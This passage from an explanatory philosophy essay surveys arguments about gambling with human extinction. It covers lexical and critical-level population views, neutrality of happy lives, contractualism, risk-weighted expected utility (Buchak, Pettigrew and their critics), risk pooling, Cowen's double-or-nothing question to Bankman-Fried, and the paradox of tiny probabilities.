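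Mogensen describes a reply, recently revived by Thomas and by Jacob Nebel, that still adds across lives but gives each life two scores, one for higher goods, such as autonomy, art and scientific understanding, and one for simple pleasures. The planner totals each score separately and ranks outcomes by the higher goods, using the simple pleasures only to break ties. No number of lives with a score of (0, 1) can then outweigh a population whose members each score (100, 0), so the planner keeps F.

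The price is that the smallest amount of a higher good outweighs any amount of simple pleasure. If the planner multiplies the scores by their probabilities, even a one-in-a-trillion drop in the chance of F would be too much to pay for any number of pleasant but simple lives. (Nebel modifies the ranking to avoid some objections.)

The two scores also affect how much the suffering of farm animals counts against F. On the ordinary total view, enough slightly bad lives can outweigh any number of good ones. With two scores, they can't if the good lives contain higher goods and the bad ones involve only a lack of simple pleasures. Mogensen suggests that this might be true of the best human lives and the lives of chickens raised for meat. The United States produced nearly nine billion of these chickens in 2007. His suggestion assumes that a chicken's life is only slightly worse than nothing. One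 assessment he cites found that such chicken farms don't cause large-scale suffering, while another writer calls the conditions "Dante-esque".

A critical level also avoids the repugnant conclusion, because lives below the level make the outcome worse however many there are. But Mogensen finds it disturbingly plausible that most animals fall below any level high enough to avoid that conclusion, even if their lives are good. The world would then be better without nearly all of them. Broome and others have defended positive critical levels partly because such levels favor long, unified lives. That reasoning might justify a level of zero for animals that live only in the present. But then enough contented ants would be better than any human civilization, which is a version of the repugnant conclusion.

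The choice between the total view and a critical-level view could matter a great deal for some versions of F. The economist Robin Hanson has imagined an economy run mainly by computer copies of human minds, many of which exist for only minutes or hours to do a single task. If their brief lives are pleasant, they could make F extremely good on the total view, but each one counts as a loss on a critical-level view.

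### Does the asymmetry favour extinction?

On the version of the asymmetry in which happy lives are worth zero, F can easily be worse than the empty universe. A successful gamble would give the eight billion people now alive about 11 trillion good years in total. If more than about one future life in 90,000 were as bad as a normal life is good, the misery would outweigh those years. The philosopher Nils Holtug has used this kind of reasoning to argue that the asymmetry favours extinction, since a few of the billions of future people would surely be miserable and the happiness of the rest would count for nothing.

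Mogensen (2021), in *Do not go gentle*, replies that Holtug has misunderstood what it means for happy lives to be neutral. Suppose Anna has a wellbeing of 5 and we could add Ben with a wellbeing of either 5 or 6. If adding a happy person leaves the world exactly as good as before, both additions are exactly as good as Anna alone, so they are equally good. But adding Ben at 6 is better than adding him at 5, because it is better for Ben and no worse for Anna. "Neutral" must therefore mean that the larger population is neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as good as the smaller one.

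This kind of neutrality can cancel out bad things. Consider three outcomes, where a dash means that the person never exists.

| Outcome | Anna | Ben | Carl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna alone | 5 | – | – |
| Two modest lives added | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| One miserable and one happy life added | 5 | −1 | 5 |

The last outcome is plausibly better than the middle one, since Carl gains more than Ben loses. If Anna alone were better than the last outcome, it would also have to be better than the middle one, which adds only lives worth living. The asymmetry rules that out. So adding a miserable life doesn't make things worse than Anna alone, as long as a happy life is added too. Broome calls this neutrality "greedy" because it swallows up bad things, and he takes it as a reason to reject the neutrality of happy lives. Mogensen argues that anyone who accepts the asymmetry must already accept greedy neutrality,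 and so can't assume, as Holtug does, that a bad thing plus a neutral thing must be bad.

He makes a similar reply to David Benatar, who argues that coming into existence always harms a person whose life contains any pain. Benatar thinks the absence of pleasure isn't bad if nobody exists to miss it, but the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to benefit. He also accepts that a life with only mild pleasure and no pain is no worse than never existing. But most of us would prefer a life with great happiness and a little pain to one with only mild pleasure. If the happier life is better, it can't be worse than never existing.

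(Negative utilitarianism, on which only suffering counts, still favours an empty universe over any future with suffering in it, but few philosophers now take this view seriously.)

Greedy neutrality can also cancel out good things, as Mogensen points out in his longer paper, so it is of little use to someone deciding whether to gamble. Suppose the planner compares outcomes that contain the same people by adding up their wellbeing. Consider a version of F in which people alive today gain nothing from success, while each of the 700 trillion later people lives one week longer. The extra weeks add up to more than the present generation's loss, so this version is better than F. But it differs from E only by adding happy lives, so under neutrality it isn't better than E. F therefore can't be better than E either, even though it gives everyone now alive 1,400 years.

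The philosopher Katie Steele (2022) reaches the related conclusion that if extra happy lives are neutral in this way, enough of them can offset, but not outweigh, terrible losses to people now alive. Future people therefore still matter even to someone who adopts the asymmetry to keep them from dominating every decision. The planner has no break-even risk, because E, S and F are all incomparable.

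### Who could object to extinction?

Contractualism avoids ranking the outcomes. According to this theory, developed by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject every principle that would permit it. In *What's wrong with human extinction?*, Finneron-Burns (2017) uses the theory to examine four possible objections to extinction: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilization, cause existing people pain or death, and traumatize people psychologically. She concludes that contractualists can admit only the last two.

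Under contractualism, an objection has to come from a person, on that person's own behalf. People who never exist cannot object, and the end of civilization matters only through its effects on people. If everyone freely decided to have no children and nobody suffered as a result, extinction would wrong no one. A launch that might kill everybody is different, because each person alive could object to the risk of an early death.

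Contractualists can have a reason to refuse some gambles, but their view doesn't give a break-even risk of the usual kind, because they generally compare individual complaints instead of adding them up. Eight billion deaths therefore don't automatically make a stronger objection than one. To judge the existential gamble, contractualists would have to compare the complaint of a healthy 20-year-old who might lose 60 years with that of a dying person who has no other hope of treatment.

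Critics reply that contractualism itself doesn't prevent future people from having a claim to exist. The dispute then returns to Broome's argument. If existing can be better for Anna than never existing, she might reasonably reject a principle that would have permitted her ancestors to let humanity die out. But she could reject it only if they hadn't let that happen, and contractualists disagree about whether an objection that nobody will ever be able to make can show that an act is wrong.

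## Should a planner be more cautious with other people's futures than a person is with their own?

Every judge so far except the contractualist maximizes expected utility, and so values a 50 per cent chance of something good exactly half as much as having it for certain. A risk-avoiding judge values that chance at less than half. In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, the philosopher Lara Buchak (2019) models this attitude with a theory called risk-weighted expected utility, and argues that we should be especially cautious when choosing for people who have not been born yet.

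### How risk-weighting works

Besides utilities and probabilities, the theory uses a risk function r, which turns probabilities into weights. The chooser starts with the utility of the worst possible outcome, since they are sure of getting at least that. They then add each step up to the next-best outcome, multiplied by r of the probability of getting at least that far. If the possible utilities from worst to best are u₁, u₂, …, uₙ, and pₖ is the probability of getting at least uₖ, the risk-weighted expected utility is

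REU = u₁ + r(p₂)·(u₂ − u₁) + … + r(pₙ)·(uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. A risk-avoiding chooser has a function such as r(p) = p², which shrinks every probability between 0 and 1, and shrinks small ones by the largest proportion.

Suppose a gamble gives a 50 per cent chance of 100 units of utility and otherwise nothing. The worst outcome is 0, and the possible gain of 100 is weighted by the square of its probability, 0.5² or 0.25, so the gamble is worth 25. Someone with this attitude to risk would rather have 30 for certain, even though the gamble's expected utility is 50. Diminishing returns can't explain the preference, because these numbers are already utilities.

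Buchak also gives an example with more steps, a job at a new company. The job has a utility of 1 if the company fails, 4 if it does moderately well, 6 if it does very well and 7 if it is a sensation. The company has an 80 per cent chance of doing at least moderately well, a 30 per cent chance of doing at least very well and a 1 per cent chance of being a sensation. With r(p) = p², the job is worth 1 + 0.64 × 3 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.0001 × 1, or about 3.1, compared with an expected utility of 4.0.

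Under this function, a gamble's value is the average result of playing it twice and keeping only the worse result. With a 50 per cent chance of 100, both plays succeed a quarter of the time, so the value is again 25.

Buchak thinks reasonable people can differ about how cautious to be. They want to make sure things don't go too badly but also to keep a chance of things going very well, and she sees no argument that settles how to weigh one aim against the other.

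In the existential gamble, the worst outcome is E, with a value of zero, and there is one step up, to F. The chooser breaks even when r(1 − x)·u(F) = u(S). With r(p) = p², this gives

x* = 1 − √[u(S)/u(F)]

The table applies this to examples from earlier sections. Its last column uses the most cautious attitude Buchak considers reasonable, which gives the worse half of the possible outcomes about five times as much weight as the better half. A function of roughly p^2.6 does this.

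| Alternative to the gamble | r(p) = p | r(p) = p² | Buchak's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person: 40 years of life instead of 1,400 | 97% | 83% | 75% |
| Planner: 10¹⁴ life-years instead of 10¹⁸ | 99.99% | 99% | 97% |
| Planner: a common-sense utopia worth 80% of F | 20% | 11% | 8% |
| Planner: the same gamble in 70 years, at a 1% risk | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Caution lowers the break-even risk in the first three rows because the alternative is certain. It makes no difference in the last row because both options there are gambles between F and E, and everyone prefers the one with the better chance of F. For the same reason, risk avoidance would not change the planner's launch date in Binder's model.

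In all of these cases E is the worst that can happen, so risk avoidance protects humanity. It can have the opposite effect if the future could be worse than nothing, a possibility that the existential gamble excludes by definition. Suppose that survival brings a 60 per cent chance of a future worth +100 and a 40 per cent chance of a miserable one worth −100. The expected value is +20, so an ordinary planner wants humanity to survive. With r(p) = p², the value is

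−100 + 0.6² × 200 = −28

This risk-avoidant planner prefers the empty universe, which is worth 0. An ordinary planner would prefer it only if the chance of misery were above 50 per cent. Risk avoidance lowers that threshold to about 29 per cent.

### Choosing for strangers

Buchak's rule is that when we choose for someone else, we should use their own attitude to risk if we know it, and otherwise assume they are as risk-avoiding as a reasonable person could be. Under this rule, a person in the first row of the table who isn't risk-avoiding may stake their own 40 years at a 97 per cent risk of death, but should refuse any risk above 75 per cent when choosing for a stranger with the same prospects.

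The rule is meant to ensure that nobody could reasonably complain that we took too big a risk with their life. Buchak compares it to running a car pool. A driver who finds that the back seat belts are broken needs the passengers' permission to drive them anyway, but doesn't need permission to repair the belts and arrive late. This holds even if every passenger would have preferred to take the risk. Tastes are different because no flavour is the safe default, so someone buying ice cream for a friend can choose chocolate on the slightest evidence that the friend prefers it.

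She applies the rule to climate policy with illustrative numbers. If people burn fuel freely, there is a 5 per cent chance of drastic warming, which gives future people a utility of −10,000, and otherwise they get 500. A precautionary policy cuts the chance of drastic warming to 1 per cent, but future people otherwise get 0. The expected utilities are −25 for free use and −100 for precaution, so a risk-neutral future person would prefer free use. With r(p) = p^2.5, which is close to Buchak's limit, the values are about −764 and −248, so precaution is much better under the rule.

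People alive today, who lose only 1,000 from drastic warming, would prefer unrestricted use of fuel even with this cautious attitude. Buchak replies that future people are at least as numerous and have more at stake, so their preferences should count for at least as much. We can't ask them about their attitudes, and she doubts that our own attitudes are good evidence of theirs, so she argues that we should assume they are very cautious.

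The weak point is an asymmetry Buchak admits she can't explain. On her view, people who end up badly off can legitimately complain that we took too much risk, but people who end up moderately well off can't legitimately complain that we took too little. Someone dying of old age after society rejected a promising gamble might think they do have a legitimate complaint. Her best evidence is that the rule fits our considered practice in cases like the seat belts, where caution takes only a few minutes.

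### Pettigrew's argument for a quiet end

In Buchak's climate case, future people exist under either policy, and the choice affects how well off they will be. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, applies a similar rule to whether there should be future people at all. His target is longtermism, the view that the most urgent priorities are to ensure that humanity has a long future and to make that future good.

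He imagines a donor who can give to the Happy Future Fund, which works to prevent extinction, give to the Quiet End Foundation, which works towards a peaceful and painless end to humanity, or keep the money. Giving to the first would lower the chance of extinction this century by one in 100,000, and giving to the second would raise it by the same amount. The other possible futures would become more or less likely in proportion.

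Pettigrew assumes the total view and counts only human pleasure and pain. One unit of value is a year of extraordinarily happy life. In the long happy future, ten billion people at a time live such lives for a billion years. In the long miserable future, the same number of people suffer as intensely as people in the happy future flourish. The last column of the table shows the weight each future gets if the donor keeps the money and r(p) = p^1.5.

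| Future | Value | Probability | Risk-adjusted weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| Long but mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹¹ | About 99% | 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

A donor who maximizes expected utility chooses the Happy Future Fund, which adds about a billion units. With r(p) = p^1.5, the ranking reverses: a gift to the Happy Future Fund makes things worse by about nine million units, and a gift to the Quiet End Foundation makes them better by the same amount. This attitude is less cautious than p², since a person who has it would need at least 36 for certain to give up a 50 per cent chance of 100. But raising a tiny probability to the power of 1.5 makes it much smaller, so the happy future gets only about a fifth as much weight as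 the miserable one, even though it is a hundred times as likely.

Pettigrew's argument has four premises:

1. The morally correct choice is the one that the correct decision theory requires, given some attitudes that are the chooser's own and some that morality sets.
2. The correct decision theory is risk-weighted expected utility.
3. Choosers should use their own probabilities and attitude to risk, if these are rational and reasonable, but their utilities should measure what is morally good.
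4. In our present situation, a moderately risk-avoiding person who does this will rank the Quiet End Foundation above the other two options.

It follows that moderately risk-avoiding people should support the Quiet End Foundation. A second version of the argument extends this conclusion to everyone, however willing they are to take risks. The third premise is now that choosers must combine the attitudes to risk of everyone the choice might affect, giving extra weight to the cautious. The fourth is now that this combined attitude also favours the Quiet End Foundation. Pettigrew cites evidence that most people are risk-avoiding and expects this to continue.

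Pettigrew supports the new third premise by imagining eight climbers roped together below a dangerous stretch of mountain. The leader has to decide whether to go on and has no time to consult the others. She knows they all agree about the probabilities and about how good or bad each outcome would be, but five would go on and three would turn back. He thinks she should turn back.

He considers Buchak's own rule too strict. It would forbid a risk even if the chance that the person affected would reject it were only one in a million, and a natural extension to groups would let one very cautious citizen veto nuclear power. So he gives cautious attitudes extra weight instead of a veto, and only where someone might come to harm. A traveller with a cautious companion may therefore choose a holiday that could be good or wonderful over one that is sure to be very good.

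Pettigrew also tests the fourth premise by changing his numbers. The Quiet End Foundation still wins at r(p) = p^1.5, or with any more cautious function of this form, whatever the initial chance of extinction. Counting animals or digital minds doesn't help the Happy Future Fund, because the miserable future might contain just as many of them. Art and science might help, since they could make the happy future better without making the miserable one worse. But the Quiet End Foundation would still win at an exponent of 1.5 even if they made the happy future 2.5 times as valuable, and at 1.6 even if they made it eight times as valuable. If both charities also spend money on improving whatever future there is, however, the Happy Future Fund soon wins at 1.5, though not at 2.

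The one-in-100,000 chance of a long happy future matters more, and Pettigrew doesn't vary it in these tests. If the happy future remains a hundred times as likely as the miserable one, a donor with an exponent of 1.5 prefers the Happy Future Fund when the chance of the happy future is above one in 10,000. That chance has to be above about 1 per cent with r(p) = p², and above 5 or 6 per cent at Buchak's limit. Someone who thinks a flourishing future is realistic, and a miserable one a hundred times less likely, can therefore be very cautious and still want humanity to survive.

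Pettigrew himself doesn't recommend giving to the Quiet End Foundation. On what we should conclude overall, he writes, "I confess, I don't know." In the published version (2024), he adds that the conclusions seem wrong to him but he can't find the mistake. Many readers will take the argument as a reason to reject the total view, or the idea that only consequences matter. He hopes it will at least make people think harder about the place of risk in moral decisions.

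### Does respect for people's attitudes support the argument?

Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, argues that Pettigrew applies people's risk attitudes to the wrong thing. Pettigrew's planner adds up everyone's wellbeing in each outcome and then applies a cautious attitude to the totals. Mogensen thinks that to respect people's attitudes, the planner should first work out how good the gamble is for each person, using that person's own attitude, and then combine the results.

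The order matters even if everyone has the same attitude. Mogensen imagines two people, Afryea and Beom-seok, whose prizes depend on which of a hundred numbered tickets a planner draws. In this version of his example, a small prize is worth 10 units of wellbeing and a large one 20, and both people have r(p) = p².

| | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | Afryea 10, Beom-seok 0 | Afryea 20, Beom-seok 10 | Afryea 0, Beom-seok 10 |
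| Lottery 2 | Afryea 10, Beom-seok 0 | Afryea 10, Beom-seok 20 | Afryea 10, Beom-seok 0 |

Lottery 2 is better for both of them. Afryea gets a sure 10 instead of a gamble worth 9.9, and Beom-seok gets a gamble worth 0.2 instead of one worth 0.12. But the two lotteries produce the same total whichever ticket comes up, so a planner who considers only totals has no reason to prefer either. Mogensen argues that respect for people's attitudes, if it means anything, must require choosing Lottery 2. The reason to choose it can't come from the value of the outcomes, which is all that Pettigrew's utilitarians are supposed to care about.

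Calculating the gamble's value for each person first doesn't help with extinction, because most of the people in F don't exist in E. Mogensen, like Arrhenius and Rabinowicz, thinks that people who never exist have no level of wellbeing, so we can't calculate how good the gamble is for them, whether we use their own attitude to risk or someone else's, and can't add up the results.

Mogensen considers three ways to avoid this problem. The planner could count only people who are certain to exist, but then respect for people's attitudes to risk would hardly bear on the distant future. The planner could assign a wellbeing of zero to people who never exist, but Mogensen finds this as hard to believe as the claim that logic has a temperature. Or the planner could work out how good each possible population's prospects would be for its members if that population existed, and then apply a cautious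 attitude to the uncertainty about which population will exist.

Under the third method, adding a happy life can lower a gamble's value. Mogensen's example has three equally likely outcomes, each with a different population, and the method gives the gamble a value of 6.67. Adding a happy person to one outcome gives it the same population as another. The method then evaluates those two outcomes together, applying the risk function once within the pair and again to the whole gamble, and the value falls to 4.56.

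Pettigrew answered an earlier draft of this paper in *Utilitarianism and risk*, a 2023 blog post. He argues that a planner has to justify their attitude to risk, not the choice it leads to. Utilitarianism specifies what is valuable but not which attitude to take towards uncertainty, so the planner can adopt the attitude of the people affected and still care only about total wellbeing.

His example is a choice between giving Asa and Bea 2 units each and a gamble that gives 5 to one of them and nothing to the other. Both are cautious and prefer the sure 2, but the gamble always produces a total of 5 instead of 4. The planner should choose the gamble even though neither wants it, and can tell them that each was considering only their own share rather than the total.

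Mogensen replies in the final version of his paper that this wouldn't satisfy Afryea and Beom-seok. A planner who chose Lottery 1 could tell them that it was as good as any alternative by the attitude the two of them share. But that would be true whatever their attitude was, so it wouldn't show that the planner had taken any notice of them.

Pettigrew's post doesn't discuss people who exist in only some outcomes, but his method avoids the problem because it uses totals, and E has a total even though most of the people in F have no wellbeing in E. Mogensen's second objection is therefore decisive only for someone who accepts his first, that respect has to begin with how good the gamble is for each person. A planner who rejects that starting point needs another reason to let people's attitudes decide how cautious to be with the total.

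### Whose attitudes count?

Pettigrew's planner also has to know whose attitudes to combine. In *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, a reply published alongside Pettigrew's paper in *The Monist*, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) doubt that this question has a workable answer, because the planner's choice affects who will exist and what attitudes they will have.

They give the example of a prospective parent. A child born now would have an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life, and would grow up cautious. A different child, born later, would certainly have a satisfactory life, but would grow up bold. The cautious child's attitude favours the safe option of having the later child, while the bold child's attitude favours the gamble of having the earlier one. Whichever child the parent has, that child's attitude implies that the parent should have had the other.

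A planner who judges each option only by the attitudes to risk of the people who would exist if it were chosen may have to choose worse lives. Suppose a parent can raise a child in a suburb, where children grow up cautious, or in a city, where they grow up bold and have slightly worse lives. Either child would have an even chance of being very happy or very unhappy. The city child's gamble looks better by a bold attitude than the suburban child's does by a cautious one, so on this approach the parent should choose the city. The difference in attitude hardly seems a good reason to give a child a worse life.

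Pettigrew expected this kind of problem, so he claimed only that a planner should refuse a risk if each population that might exist, considered separately, would be cautious enough to refuse it. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think this condition is unlikely to hold, and that the same puzzles arise again if all the populations are cautious but to different degrees.

They also question whether we should defer to other people's attitudes to risk at all. If such an attitude is only a personal judgement about how to pursue one's goals, and not part of what is good for a person, a planner who wants to do good has little reason to adopt it. Elected representatives may be an exception. A simpler explanation of the climbing example is that the leader shouldn't expose people to serious harm without their consent. This also explains why a doctor may perform a risky but beneficial operation on a patient who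 has agreed to it, even without knowing how cautious the patient usually is.

That explanation gives no support to the Quiet End Foundation, which would itself be making a drastic choice for everyone else.

Even a planner who ought to be very cautious would have better options than hastening extinction. To avoid a long miserable future, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh suggest working directly against its likely causes, such as permanent totalitarianism or factory farming. For the same reduction in the chance of misery, making a good future more likely is better than making extinction more likely, whatever the planner's attitude to risk. They also think that humanity is very unlikely to end voluntarily, and that violent attempts to end it could leave survivors in a worse world. These points count against Pettigrew's fourth premise as a guide to action, but not against his claim that a cautious planner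 could prefer E if it were painless and certain.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh find a stranger consequence of the theory itself. They imagine two planets with a 70 per cent chance of both becoming utopias, worth +100 each, and a 30 per cent chance of both becoming dystopias, worth −100 each. With r(p) = p², letting civilization develop on one planet is worth −2, so a cautious planner would prefer that planet to be empty. Humanity can die out now, or wait for a technology that has a 50 per cent chance of letting it prevent civilization on the other planet too. Waiting seems better for someone who wants both planets empty, yet dying out now is worth −2 and waiting is worth −15.5. The added chance of a middling outcome, with both planets empty, reduces the weight given to utopia so much that the whole gamble is worth less. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh leave open whether this is a good enough reason to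 reject the theory.

### Can a planner pool the risks?

The philosopher H. Orri Stefánsson, in *Longtermism and social risk-taking*, starts from a similar cautious attitude but argues that thinking about the long term should often make a planner bolder. Suppose a policy has an even chance of costing people 1 unit of wellbeing or gaining them 2. With r(p) = p², it is worth −1 + 0.25 × 3, or −0.25, so a planner considering it alone will reject it. Three such policies together are worth +0.09 if their outcomes are independent. With a hundred, there is little risk to avoid, because gains from some policies largely offset losses from others. The expected gain is 50 units, and the chance of an overall loss is only 0.04 per cent.

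Pooling policies works only if they are sufficiently independent. If all three succeed or fail together, the package is worth −0.75, three times as bad as one policy alone. Stefánsson's example of policies that are too closely linked is lifting Covid-19 restrictions in preschools and in high schools, since if one turns out badly the other probably will too. Raising the top rate of tax and legalizing drugs are probably independent enough to pool.

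Pooling is also difficult because the policies usually come one at a time. A planner who knows which policy is the last will reject it, because no later policies are left to pool it with. Expecting this, the planner will also reject the one before, and so on back to the first. To get the benefit of pooling, the planner has to commit to the whole series, perhaps through a law that binds later governments.

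Stefánsson's second argument applies even to a single gamble, because the future is already uncertain and one more small gamble hardly adds to the uncertainty. He imagines a future whose total wellbeing could be anywhere from −5 to 205, with an average of 100. A cautious planner values this future at 62.0 without the policy and at 62.3 with it. The policy therefore adds about 0.25, even though it was worth −0.25 when considered on its own.

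Both arguments assume that society can absorb a loss. Stefánsson warns that a bad policy may be hard to reverse, as when Sweden opened state-funded education to private companies in the 1990s. He writes that most experts now think the change did more harm than good, but the companies that profit from it have lobbied successfully to keep it. If a policy causes a loss in every generation, the total loss is no longer small compared with the future.

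Extinction risk can't be pooled, because extinction removes the later gains that would have made up for the loss. Suppose the planner faces an even chance of gaining 2 units or going extinct, followed by a series of Stefánsson's ordinary policies. If the planner looks ahead only to the next two policies, which aren't worth accepting, there is little to lose, and the extinction gamble is worth 0.5. If the planner looks ahead to the next hundred, declining the gamble leaves a future worth about 42, while taking it leaves one worth about 11. Looking further ahead therefore makes the planner more willing to accept ordinary policies but leads them to refuse the extinction gamble.

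A planner also cannot pool an extinction risk across people. Suppose everyone now alive has a 70 per cent chance of living 1,400 years and otherwise dies at once. If the risks are independent, almost exactly 70 per cent of people will survive, so a planner who adds up life-years before adjusting for risk values the gamble at 980 years per person, however cautious they are. If everyone lives or dies together, a planner with r(p) = p² values it at 686 years per person. This planner considers a 30 per cent chance that everyone dies much worse than the certain death of a random 30 per cent, whereas Bostrom treated the two as equivalent.

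A self-interested person with the same attitude to risk values their own chance at 686 years equally in both cases. So when the risks are independent, the planner is bolder with other people's lives than those people would be with their own, which is the conflict Mogensen pointed out. The conflict disappears when everyone now alive shares the same fate and the same prospects. A planner who counts only those people should then accept the same risk they would accept for themselves. Under Buchak's rule, the planner should accept less only if the planner doesn't know how much risk they would accept.

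## Should anyone keep playing double or nothing with the world?

A series of extinction gambles can look attractive at every step and disastrous as a whole, because one loss wipes out all the earlier wins. The best-known example comes from a 2022 podcast interview, Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism*. The economist Tyler Cowen described a game with a 51 per cent chance of creating a second Earth elsewhere and a 49 per cent chance that everything disappears. He asked Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and had promised to give away nearly all his fortune, whether he would play and then keep playing, double or nothing.

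If two Earths are exactly twice as good as one, each round multiplies the expected value by 0.51 × 2, or 1.02. The chance that anything is left after n rounds is 0.51ⁿ.

| Rounds | Earths if every round succeeds | Chance that anything is left | Expected number of Earths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 51% | 1.02 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 in 840 | 1.22 |
| 20 | About a million | 1 in 706,000 | 1.49 |

Bankman-Fried had just said he felt strongly that a utilitarian should be risk-neutral about social welfare, and he did not object in principle to the game. When Cowen suggested that repeated play would end in nonexistence, Bankman-Fried replied that it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

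That is true for any fixed number of rounds, however slim the chance. But a player who never stops is certain to lose everything, and because one more round always adds another 2 per cent, any plan to quit after a certain number of rounds is worse, by expected value, than a plan to play one round longer.

As a caveat, Bankman-Fried assumed that the two Earths would be in separate universes, since people from the first might otherwise have settled the second eventually. This matters a great deal on the total view, where most of the Earth's value lies in the people who could one day spread out from it. In a shared universe, a second Earth would mainly give them a head start. In the running example, F lasts a hundred million years, so even a head start of a million years would justify a risk of only about 1 per cent.

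A purely self-interested person should refuse Cowen's game however small the risk, because the second Earth would be full of strangers. A planner who counts only existing people should refuse it too. An impartial planner who holds the total view with linear value accepts, because the chance of winning is better than the 50 per cent needed to break even. Self-concern makes a chooser more cautious here, as it did when the alternative was a modest permanent future.

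### In defence of the bet

People who defend taking the bet argue that most of us imagine far too small a prize. The planner is staking everyone alive and every later generation, so the prize has to be worth as much as all of them together. Doubling the population for a while would not come close. A better picture might be a world in which nobody ages or suffers and everyone is much wiser, and some people who would never stake the world on a spare Earth might toss a coin for that. (This prize also goes to people who already exist, so it could tempt a self-interested person as well.)

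The defence works less well for repeated play. After a few wins, it becomes hard to imagine what could make the world twice as good again. Defenders of the bet expect to reach a point where nothing could, and they would stop there. But this implies that value has a ceiling, so they can justify playing a few rounds and then stopping only by giving up the linear value that seemed to require playing for ever.

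In November 2022, the month FTX collapsed, Aaronson wrote in *Sam Bankman-Fried and the geometry of conscience* that he would have advised Bankman-Fried to value money logarithmically, or at least with diminishing returns, so that $1 billion in hand counts for more than an even chance of $15 billion. A gambler with log utility who has a 51 per cent chance of doubling a stake and a 49 per cent chance of losing it will bet only 2 per cent of their money each time.

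But nobody can stake 2 per cent of humanity's survival. A planner who valued Earths logarithmically would also refuse even a one-in-a-trillion risk of losing the last one, whatever the prize, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

A gentler curve avoids this. If value rises with the square root of the number of Earths, a second Earth adds only 41 per cent, and the break-even risk is 29 per cent, so the planner turns Cowen down. But if he offers four Earths instead of two, the value doubles and the planner plays. If returns diminish but value never levels off, the planner needs a larger prize but will still gamble the world for it.

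In *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization*, Cowen later quoted the judge who sentenced Bankman-Fried in March 2024. The judge described him as willing to flip a coin over the continued existence of life on Earth. Bankman-Fried's crimes involved spending his customers' money, which most utilitarians would also condemn, so we can't judge from those crimes whether his answer to Cowen was wrong.

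### Reckless, timid or non-transitive

A 49 per cent risk is easy to refuse, but *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) considers a series of much smaller risks. A dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years but has only a 99.9 per cent chance of working. He then offers a hundred years for another 0.1 per cent cut in the chance, and so on.

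| Trades | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Certain |
| 4 | 10,000 | 99.6% |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | 50% |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ | Less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Each trade seems better than keeping the current ticket, but someone who accepts all 50,000 will almost certainly die that night. The devil could make the same offers to a planner, with good lives in place of years. Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of how to value such prospects has at least one of three unattractive features.

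| | For one person | For a planner |
|---|---|---|
| Reckless | Would give up a century of happy life for a one-in-a-trillion chance of a long enough life | Would give up a flourishing civilization for a one-in-a-trillion chance of a large enough one |
| Timid | At some point refuses a tiny extra risk of death for any number of extra years | At some point refuses a tiny extra risk of extinction for any number of extra lives |
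| Non-transitive | Thinks each ticket better than the one before, but not the last better than the first | Thinks the same about a series of ever larger and less likely populations |

The proof is short. If a theory isn't timid, then for every ticket there is a better one with a slightly lower chance of winning and a prize large enough to make up for it. A long enough chain of such tickets brings the chance of winning as close to zero as we like. If "better than" is transitive, the last ticket must be better than the first, so the theory is reckless.

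Refusing Cowen's game doesn't make someone timid in this sense, because a drop from certainty to 51 per cent isn't tiny. The planner with the square-root curve refuses that game but accepts all 50,000 of the devil's trades.

Buchak's kind of caution doesn't prevent recklessness either. With r(p) = p², a one-in-a-million chance gets a weight of one in a trillion, but the planner still prefers it to a sure thing if the prize is more than a trillion times as good. To avoid recklessness, the planner also needs a ceiling on utility.

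Another idea is to ignore very small probabilities. The simplest version fails because any outcome, described in enough detail, is extremely unlikely. Beckstead and Thomas avoid this problem by ignoring only the most extreme outcomes, except to break ties. If the cut-off is one in 100,000, a chance just below it of creating 10⁸⁰ good lives is no better than a chance just above it of creating one good life. The planner would still give up any sure thing for a large enough prize at odds slightly better than the cut-off.

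The philosopher Larry Temkin has explored giving up transitivity. A person who prefers each new ticket to the one before, but prefers the first ticket to the final one, could pay the devil a small fee for every trade, pay again to get the first ticket back, and then start over.

The forum post *puzzles for some* suggests choosing a policy for the whole series instead of judging each trade separately. Someone who wants a long life and dislikes risk could decide in advance to stop after four trades, with 10,000 years almost assured. This is sensible and might stop them from getting carried away. But the policies "stop after four" and "stop after five" lead to the same tickets as before, so anyone who prefers the first still has to explain why nine times as many extra years aren't worth another 0.1 per cent risk. The post answers that a person may simply be happy to be timid.

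The post *puzzles for everyone*, to which *puzzles for some* replies, points out that the paradox applies to any theory that ranks uncertain prospects, though critics often treat it as a problem for utilitarians. It also notes that a theory hasn't solved the paradox if it doesn't rank such prospects. The post expresses the hope that some mixture of partiality and diminishing returns will at least rule out double-or-nothing gambles with the world.

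Suppose a planner gives people who already exist twice as much weight as people the gamble would create. A second Earth then adds half as much value as the first, and the break-even risk in Cowen's game falls from 50 to 33 per cent. The risk stays at 33 per cent in later rounds, because after each win the people on all the Earths already exist. But this planner would still accept a 51 per cent chance of four Earths, so partiality can't rule out such gambles without diminishing returns.

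Recklessness has its own problem, which is that it can rank a gamble above every one of the gamble's possible outcomes. In the St Petersburg game, a coin is tossed until it lands heads. The prize is 2 units if that happens on the first toss, 4 if on the second, 8 if on the third, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite, although every possible prize is finite. A reckless player would therefore hand back any prize, however large, for another turn.

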